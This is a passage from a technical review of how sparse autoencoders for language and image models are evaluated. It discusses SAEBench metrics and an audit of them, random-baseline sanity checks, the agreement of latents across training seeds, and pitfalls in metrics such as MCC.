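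Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest value over all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried both approaches on 60 of their datasets, chosen at random. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets (one or two wins) when they used the last token, and on 19.6 percent when they used all tokens. But the ordinary methods did not have access to the whole text in that comparison. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, the SAE probes' share of wins fell from 19.6 to 8.7 percent.

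These experiments are strong evidence that current SAEs add little for someone who already has labels, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. If a concept lies along one direction, a linear probe can find it without a list of the other directions.

### SAEBench

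Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to help researchers choose between SAE designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. The SAEs covered seven designs and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

| Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with their reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicts the next token |
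| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Predict 35 labels from five datasets, using 1, 2 or 5 latents |
| Absorption | Measure how far other latents take over from the main latents for a token's first letter |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about an entity and check that other facts stay the same |
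| Unlearning | Suppress latents related to biology and check that only dangerous biological knowledge suffers |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Remove an unwanted concept from a biased classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Damage one classifier and check that related ones still work |

RAVEL resembles the steering tests on generated sentences, but it changes facts instead of tense or sentiment. The tester copies some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. An optimisation procedure selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. A supervised method scored 0.87.

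### Gender and profession in biographies

SCR and TPP are easiest to understand with Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labeled with profession and gender. In SCR, the tester first trains a deliberately bad classifier. It is a linear probe that distinguishes professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training set are men and all the nurses are women, so it can use profession, gender or both. The test set also contains female professors and male nurses, and a probe that relies on gender misclassifies some of them.

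Next, the tester finds the latents that contribute most to predicting gender, sets them to zero, and tests the same probe again. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

For example, if zeroing the gender latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.78, and a probe trained directly on profession reaches 0.96, SCR is 0.18/0.36, or 0.5. A high score requires gender to be in a small number of latents that don't also carry profession. If the tester zeroes only some of a concept's latents, the probe can still detect the concept from the rest. Steering is less demanding, because a few strong latents can change the model's behaviour even if many others carry the same concept.

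TPP doesn't need two correlated labels. The tester trains a separate probe for each of several professions, such as dentist, architect and accountant. Zeroing the latents most relevant to dentists should then damage the dentist probe and leave the others alone:

TPP = average accuracy drop of the targeted probe − average accuracy drop of the others

If the dentist probe falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the other probes fall by 0.02 on average, the result for dentists is 0.20 - 0.02 = 0.18. The tester repeats this for each profession and averages the results.

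Karvonen and colleagues zeroed 20 latents in their main results, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. At L0 values between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), despite slightly worse reconstruction. Most designs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability as they got wider, but worse on absorption and SCR. The researchers suspect that wider SAEs split concepts into more pieces, which the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE help to prevent.

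On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less robustly. That is plausible, but it means a SAEBench score depends on the language model as well as the SAE. As with the chess model, a poor score could mean there was little for the SAE to find.

### Repeat noise and training

SAEBench became the standard way to compare SAEs. In May 2026, David Chanin, who had worked on both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, audited its reliability in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, and a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

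Chanin first ran each test five times on the same GemmaScope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the score is noise from the test. The table gives this noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column shows the smallest difference in score needed to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that two SAEs tested once each really differ.

| Metric | Mean score | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
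|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

At 50 latents, two SAEs' TPP scores would have to differ by nearly as much as the score itself for the difference to be reliable. At ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the mean is 0.025 and the noise is 39 percent, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.04, more than the mean itself. Percentages exaggerate noise when a score is close to zero, but here the absolute numbers are bad as well. Researchers can reduce noise, as the newer version of sparse probing shows. Chanin credits its greater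 reliability to a larger collection of datasets and more careful probe fitting.

Next he trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more latents zeroed, SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs as training went on. With ten latents zeroed, TPP rose in all four, but SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. Taken at face value, the falling scores imply that training makes an SAE worse.

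This is less clearly incorrect than Chanin suggests, because training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could improve on both while splitting concepts into more pieces. Karvonen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why wider SAEs score worse on SCR. A falling score could therefore reflect a real decline, and the only way to find out is to test SAEs whose quality is known.

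The audit's other experiment on Gemma-2-2B was closer to how researchers use SAEBench, which is to compare small variations on one design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups sampled at each training step, with three copies of each. Of the 34 scores he examined, many of them the same metric at different settings, only seven separated the four versions more clearly than chance would. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were the combined RAVEL score and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 5.

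For SCR at ten latents, a different version scored best in each of the three sets of copies, so a researcher who trained each version once would have chosen a version more or less at random. The metrics also gave different rankings. The average rank correlation between them was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 on the similar ones.

However, we don't know how much the four Matryoshka versions differ in quality, and a good metric should not separate SAEs that are equally good. The seven successful scores show that the versions differ in some respects, but these may not be differences that SCR and TPP should detect.

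### Checking the benchmarks against known features

Chanin went back to synthetic activations to learn whether the scores track true quality. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He could calculate each SAE's direction MCC and F1 against the true features, then check whether the benchmarks ranked the SAEs in a similar order.

This required synthetic versions of the labelled datasets. For sparse probing, the task changes from recognising French text to telling whether a given feature is active. Some tasks combine two or three features, because a human concept may correspond to more than one. "The letter L", for example, might have one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. For TPP, four children of the same parent replace the professions. For SCR, two features from different trees replace profession and gender.

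The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if the benchmark and the true measure rank the SAEs identically and −1 if the rankings are reversed. All the rows use features common enough that an SAE with 4,096 latents should have learned them.

| Benchmark | Latents used | Correlation with direction MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
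| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, at least at tracking direction MCC, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents and single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their direction MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at ten latents has no relation to direction MCC and a strongly negative relation to F1. TPP also tracked direction MCC better on rare features, for which the SAEs were not expected to have latents, than on common ones.

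Even at ten latents, where SCR otherwise looks acceptable, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin constructed the perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common features, with exactly the right directions and firings. One possible reason for the low ranking is that the test always zeroes a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE needs only one or two for the unwanted concept, so zeroing the other eight or nine may remove useful information. This would also help explain why the correlation turns negative when the test zeroes hundreds of latents. At those settings, the decline during training looks more like a fault in the metric than a real loss of quality.

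Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. I think the case against TPP is strong, since it fails on both noise and validity. The case against SCR at ten latents depends more on the perfect SAE and on changes to the generator. When Chanin changed how often features fire and how much their strengths vary, SCR's correlation with direction MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. But he trained only five SAEs for each variation, so each correlation is imprecise. If researchers drop both metrics, Matryoshka SAEs keep three of their five wins on SAEBench (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing).

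Automated interpretability and RAVEL could not go through the same check, because synthetic activations come with neither text nor a language model. Automated interpretability needs text to describe, and RAVEL needs a model that can complete sentences about, for example, Paris. RAVEL's combined score is among the most repeatable in the audit and separates similar SAEs, but without that check there is no direct evidence that it tracks the recovery of true features.

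In a simpler experiment, Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell to about zero. Automated interpretability stayed at 0.79, and sparse probing hardly changed. An SAE whose reconstructions are nonsense can therefore score about as well as an intact one on automated interpretability and sparse probing, because these two tests don't use the decoder and, like label MCC, measure only detection.

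### Labelled photographs

Image datasets often have more detailed labels than text datasets. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) used two of them to test SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, models that turn images into vectors. The CUB dataset contains photographs of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as bill colour or breast pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

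Klotz and colleagues treated each latent as either on or off for each image and compared this pattern with the labels using F1. Because an SAE can split a concept across several latents, they also matched groups of up to three latents to a concept. They picked the latent that fit the label best, set aside the images it accounted for, and looked for a latent that fit the remainder, stopping when another latent no longer improved F1. A group counted as on if any of its latents was on. The matching score is the average F1 over all concepts, minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They subtracted this baseline because a larger SAE offers more chances for an accidental match.

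A latent can match a label for the wrong reason, so the researchers also tested what happens when one thing in a photograph changes. They used an image-editing model to give a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene. This produced 2,933 usable pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their second metric, the TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond:

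TAPAScore = change in latents for the added concept − change in latents for the removed concept

Each change is the share of pairs in which the matched group switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 percent of pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 30 percent, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The scene pairs only remove objects, so their score has only the second term.

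Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents for every SAE design, which is consistent with the splitting that Mueller and colleagues found in language models. But all the SAEs still scored well below linear probes on the same vectors.

The effect of size was less consistent. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, all four designs matched the labels better as they grew, but the response to edits eventually declined for every design except Matryoshka. Across SAEs, the two metrics were positively correlated on the birds but almost unrelated on the scenes, at least for groups of latents. A better match to the labels therefore didn't reliably mean that the latents followed the concept itself.

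Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. The largest in their study had 4,096 latents, far fewer than many SAEs for language models, so the sizes probably won't carry over to those. But the trend agrees with SAEBench, where wider SAEs of most designs also isolated concepts less well.

The edited images also have errors. People rejected 36 percent of the scene edits that had passed an automatic check, mostly because some of the object was still visible. The researchers therefore had people check every scene pair they kept. People did not check all the bird pairs, and the researchers estimate that up to about 10 percent of the unchecked ones are faulty.

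### What human labels miss

The most obvious gap is that datasets cover few concepts. SAEBench's sparse probing has 35 tasks and uses at most five latents for each, so in an SAE with 65,000 latents it can examine no more than 175, or less than 0.3 percent. The score would be the same whether the others were excellent or meaningless. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched latents may represent unlabeled backgrounds or low-level visual properties that are still important to the model. This gap is a particular problem for SAEs because much of their appeal is that they might reveal concepts nobody was looking for.

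Labels can also be wrong, or fine for one purpose and too vague for another. Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76. The researchers read the sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed, and found that many of those marked as grammatical were ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. In an earlier check by native speakers, the figure was 13 percent.

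On the sentences where the language models disagreed with the labels, the single latent agreed with the models more often than either a larger SAE probe or logistic regression did. The language models can be wrong about English grammar, but this suggests that the latent scored lower against the original labels partly because it classified some mislabelled sentences correctly. The ability to expose labelling errors isn't unique to SAEs, since the researchers also found many of the mislabelled sentences using logistic regression.

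The main problem is that concepts occur together, so a latent can predict a label very well without representing the labelled concept. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A latent with an AUROC of 0.82 on this task fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts usually ended with a full stop, while people's texts more often ended with a space. In another dataset, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78.

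The same thing can happen with photographs. If most birds with a certain breast pattern belong to one species, a latent for the species will match the label for the pattern, and only an edited picture will show the difference. SCR avoids the problem by testing on female professors and male nurses, but this works only because Bias in Bios has labels for gender as well as profession, whereas the ChatGPT dataset had no labels for the last character of each text.

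## Random baselines and repeated training on natural data

Researchers can test an SAE on unlabelled text by comparing it with a baseline that ought to fail, such as an SAE with random directions or one fitted to an untrained language model. If the baseline scores as well as the real SAE, a high score is poor evidence that the SAE found what the model learned. Researchers can also train a second SAE in the same way from a different random start. If there is one correct list of features and training finds it, the two SAEs should agree.

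Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied random baselines to real models. They began with a synthetic experiment to show how much a sparse autoencoder can miss even when its reconstruction is good.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each sample. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so these SAEs had the right width and sparsity, unlike the narrow ones in SynthSAEBench. All features were equally common in one setting, while in the other, which is closer to language, firing probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100.

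| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing designs still had an explained variance of about 0.67, though BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. With unequal frequencies, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, even though TopK had recovered several times as many features as the others.

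The 7 to 9 percent figure counts every feature equally, however rarely it fires. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, and with these firing probabilities the most common 9 percent account for nearly 60 percent of all firings. The SAEs therefore missed most of the features but a much smaller share of the firings in a typical activation. This doesn't apply when all features fire equally often, because the share of features missed is then also the share of firings missed.

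These data are also hard. For 20 active features out of 3,200, Garg and colleagues' formula k log(m/k) gives about 101, almost exactly the number of available dimensions, while k² is 400. The formulas leave out constant factors, but they suggest that a linear encoder can't read these features accurately. Even with the correct directions, the interference on each reading would be about half the strength of an active feature, and dozens of inactive features would look active in every sample. TopK's near-perfect result shows that an SAE can still learn the directions, at least when no feature is rare.

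It is less clear why TopK succeeded. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. But the true number of active features varies from sample to sample, and only BatchTopK can adjust to this, so one might have expected it to do better than TopK. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. The two papers used different scores and probably different training settings, and nobody has explained the conflict.

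### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

In the real-model half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They compared each ordinary SAE with three deliberately weakened versions.

In the Frozen Decoder version, the latents' directions keep their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder and the offsets. For the main results, the researchers drew these directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they are not entirely arbitrary.

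In the Frozen Encoder version, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts the threshold at which the latent fires and the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder version lets the decoder directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that falls below this limit. The idea came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5 percent of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with a final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved.

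The headline comparison is between trained SAEs and the best baseline on each test: 0.90 against 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing, which here means RAVEL. Different baselines supply these numbers. The Frozen Decoder gives the probing score and the Soft-Frozen Decoder the other two. The full results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 look less even:

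| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every metric. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the researchers made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on RAVEL, even though each comparison used only three random seeds. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs overall, though the gaps are small enough to be worrying.

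RAVEL scores also need to be compared with 0.5, which is roughly what an edit that does nothing should score, because half of the score rewards leaving other facts unchanged. One Frozen Decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B had zero explained variance and probing performance at chance, but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The baselines come close at that layer because even the trained SAE barely works there. On the Gemma layer in the table, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 reference, while the Frozen Decoder scores only 0.05 above it.

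### SAEs, metrics or both

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the only baseline that matches the trained SAE at editing, and it is much less random than it sounds. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature has learned a lot about it.

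Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That rules out a close match but not a partial one. Their own variations suggest that the partial match matters, since a small learned component seems to account for much of the performance. When they tighten the limit to 0.95, the learned component can be at most about 0.31, and the RAVEL score is 0.681, compared with 0.562 for uniformly random directions that cannot move.

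The fully frozen versions are stronger evidence against the metrics. Chanin's shuffled decoder showed that sparse probing and automated interpretability do not use the decoder, so random decoder directions need not lower their scores as long as the encoder can learn. Probing also picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and with so many candidates some will fit by chance. The Frozen Encoder result is harder to dismiss this way. Its latents respond to random combinations of the activation's entries, yet about 30 percent of them scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5. This is probably because Gemma-2-2B's activations are already organised. If texts about measurements have similar activations, a random direction with a high threshold can pick out many of them, and a language model will describe the result sensibly.

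The experiment shows that passing these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, but it does not show that the trained SAEs have failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Still, much of the case for SAEs rested on these scores, and an advantage of only 0.03 over random directions removes most of that support. The synthetic half does count against particular designs, given its assumptions about how features work.

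They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric. This takes few resources compared with the alternatives. A baseline of this kind had already exposed the weakness of the web-text SAEs in Makelov and colleagues' study.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another way to build a baseline is to leave the SAE alone and randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with several altered ones:

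| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | The model as it was before any training |
| Re-randomised, all weights | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but the trained vectors for individual tokens stay |
| Control | The trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word never looks the same twice |

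They used a form of automated interpretability in which the judge reads a latent's description and texts with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the latent activated on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar. In the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

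Latents that respond to single tokens explain much of this. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network still gives the same token similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, and such a latent is easy to describe. The control removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also show why random weights need not destroy the sparse structure of their input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with new directions.

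A different measurement, the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent, did separate trained models from randomised ones. Entropy is low if a latent fires on one token and high if it fires on many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

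Karvonen and colleagues' chess test separated trained and random models much more clearly. Heap and colleagues reply that language is different, because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful by itself, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. The tests also differed. The chess test checked for specific properties that no single move reveals, while automated interpretability accepts any pattern that a language model can describe, so a latent for "papers" can get full marks even if the model has learned nothing.

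Researchers disagree about what the finding means. Korznikov and colleagues list it as evidence that SAEs find spurious features in models with no learned structure. Heap and colleagues more cautiously point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which preserves or amplifies the structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to put the blame on the metrics. This seems right, since a latent for "papers" correctly describes something in the activations, even though training didn't put it there.

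### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs can be compared without labels or a random baseline. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

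Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Wider SAEs agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which weakens the case for preferring TopK because of its result on 3,200 planted features.

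The unshared latents tended to have worse descriptions, but one had a clear description: abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Two SAEs can disagree in this way for at least two reasons that don't imply a fault in either. If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, each SAE could find a different subset of the true features, and every latent in both could be correct. The SAEs could also divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose part of the activation varies freely in a plane and no angle is more common than any other. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest directions in the other SAE, for a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would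 count as shared, even though both SAEs would reconstruct activations in the plane equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, present evidence for the second explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated each latent's chance of reappearing:

reappearance rate of latent i = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine similarity ≥ 0.7) / 95

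The average was about 0.75. This is higher than in the Pythia experiment, but the criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder, and the SAEs had half as many latents. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. They occupied roughly the same dimensions in each SAE, even though their individual directions differed.

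Removing stable latents from an SAE also did much more damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. Someone studying one SAE could therefore use a few extra training runs to decide which latents deserve attention. A low stability ranking is only weak evidence that a latent is wrong, since in the example of the plane no choice of directions is better than another.

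### How agreement grows with data

Longer training increased agreement, so the runs might converge with enough data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction approached the reference's level early, and most SAEBench scores either changed little or fluctuated without a clear trend, but agreement with the reference kept rising. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B under the same strict criterion that Paulo and Belrose used.

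| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner in both pairings | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An SAE trained on 5 million activations can thus look fully trained on the usual metrics even though almost none of its latents are the ones that training on more data would produce. The practical advice is sensible. A small amount of training data may be enough for comparing reconstruction, but anyone making a claim about an individual latent should check that it reappears in another training run.

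However, these results may overstate how much the SAEs agree because of what they learned. In two of the three example pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same position in their respective SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 positions, this would almost never happen by chance, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random values. If directions move as little in early training as Korznikov and colleagues observed, some of the agreement comes from those shared starting values. One of the pairs with identical positions had an average similarity below 0.2 and quite different descriptions, which is consistent with this explanation.

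Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data should end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. Both SAEs must have the same training objective, both samples must give an increasingly accurate estimate of the average loss, and training must get close to the best possible solution. The solution must also be identifiable, which means that every solution with the lowest loss contains the same directions, apart from their order. More data can improve the estimate of the loss, but it cannot make the solution identifiable. In the plane with no preferred angle, for example, two SAEs trained on unlimited data could still learn different directions.

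### Replacing the encoder

*Beyond SAEs* tries to improve agreement by changing the method. According to Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, part of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to guess all the latents' strengths in a single step. Bad guesses then push the decoder's directions the wrong way during training. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves a small optimisation problem for every activation x:

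minimise ½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with no negative entries in z

This is sparse coding, which is older than SAEs. ConSDL then recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. When it updates the latents' directions, it also penalises latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

On synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 to 12,288 features, ConSDL recovered nearly everything in all 16 settings, while ordinary SAEs got much worse as the number of features grew and their frequencies became less equal. A simpler test isolated the encoder's share of the problem by keeping a trained ReLU SAE's directions and recalculating only the strengths. With 3,072 features, the average correlation between true and estimated strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, it stayed below 0.2 because the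 directions themselves were wrong.

On real activations from two image models and two language models (GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M), ConSDL's matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of its matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the strongest design on each measure. ConSDL improves agreement on strengths much more clearly than on directions, and it takes more computation. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

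Higher agreement between runs did not bring a better match with human labels. In sparse probing with five latents on Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.78 and TopK 0.80. On one of the image models, ConSDL had several latents for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, while a ReLU SAE had one for beer bottles. The extra latents could be a finer and more accurate description, or they could be the same splitting that lowers scores on other tests, now repeated in every run.

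### Agreement on the wrong answer

If a model's activations have a unique correct decomposition and a method always finds it, separate runs must agree. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one of these conditions fails. But runs can also agree on a wrong decomposition, because runs that share a loss function share the errors it causes.

Absorption shows this. In the animal and dog example, the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the correct one, so every run that minimises the loss will learn the same faulty pair of latents. More data and better optimisation would make this outcome more certain.

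Choi and colleagues report that, across methods and settings in their synthetic data, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. They add that agreement doesn't by itself establish recovery. This caution matters because their generator selects features independently of one another, while hedging and absorption both need features that fire together. Their data therefore leave out the main known ways in which every run could make the same mistake. Repeating the comparison on data with correlated features and hierarchies, such as those from SynthSAEBench, would be more informative.

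Agreement between runs can also be high for reasons that have little to do with features. When Choi and colleagues ran their method on an image model without the penalty on similar directions, the average similarity between runs was 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were near-duplicates of others. With the penalty, only one near-duplicate remained and the average similarity fell to 0.78.

Shared starting values can also cause false agreement between SAEs, and a tester can easily overlook them. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in GemmaScope started from the same random seed. Another group had matched latents between GemmaScope SAEs on neighbouring layers and found good correspondence. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed.

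## How metrics, sample size and concept choice change the result

An SAE's score also depends on how the tester matches latents to concepts, how many labelled examples they use, how common each concept is among those examples, and which concepts they test. Joshi and colleagues studied the metrics without training any SAEs. They generated known quantities and computed representations from them by formula, sometimes keeping the quantities separate and sometimes mixing them, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

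They focused on MCC with one-to-one matching, the disentanglement score from DCI, and R², the share of the variation in the true quantities that a probe can predict from all the latents together. Of 62 papers they reviewed in neighbouring fields, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

### Correlated concepts

Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 in the test data, and an SAE has one latent that tracks the first concept perfectly but none that tracks the second. Mueller and colleagues' label MCC matches each concept to its most correlated latent and lets concepts share a latent, so both are matched to the same one. The correlations are 1 and 0.9, which average to a label MCC of 0.95, even though the SAE has no latent that tracks the second concept.

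One-to-one matching pairs this latent with the first concept and a different latent with the second. If the other latents are unrelated to both concepts, the second correlation is about 0 and the score falls to 0.5. But an SAE can still easily score high under this stricter rule. If it has a duplicate of the first latent, the matching pairs the duplicate with the second concept and the score is 0.95 again. If it has only one latent, there is only one pair to average over, and the score is 1.

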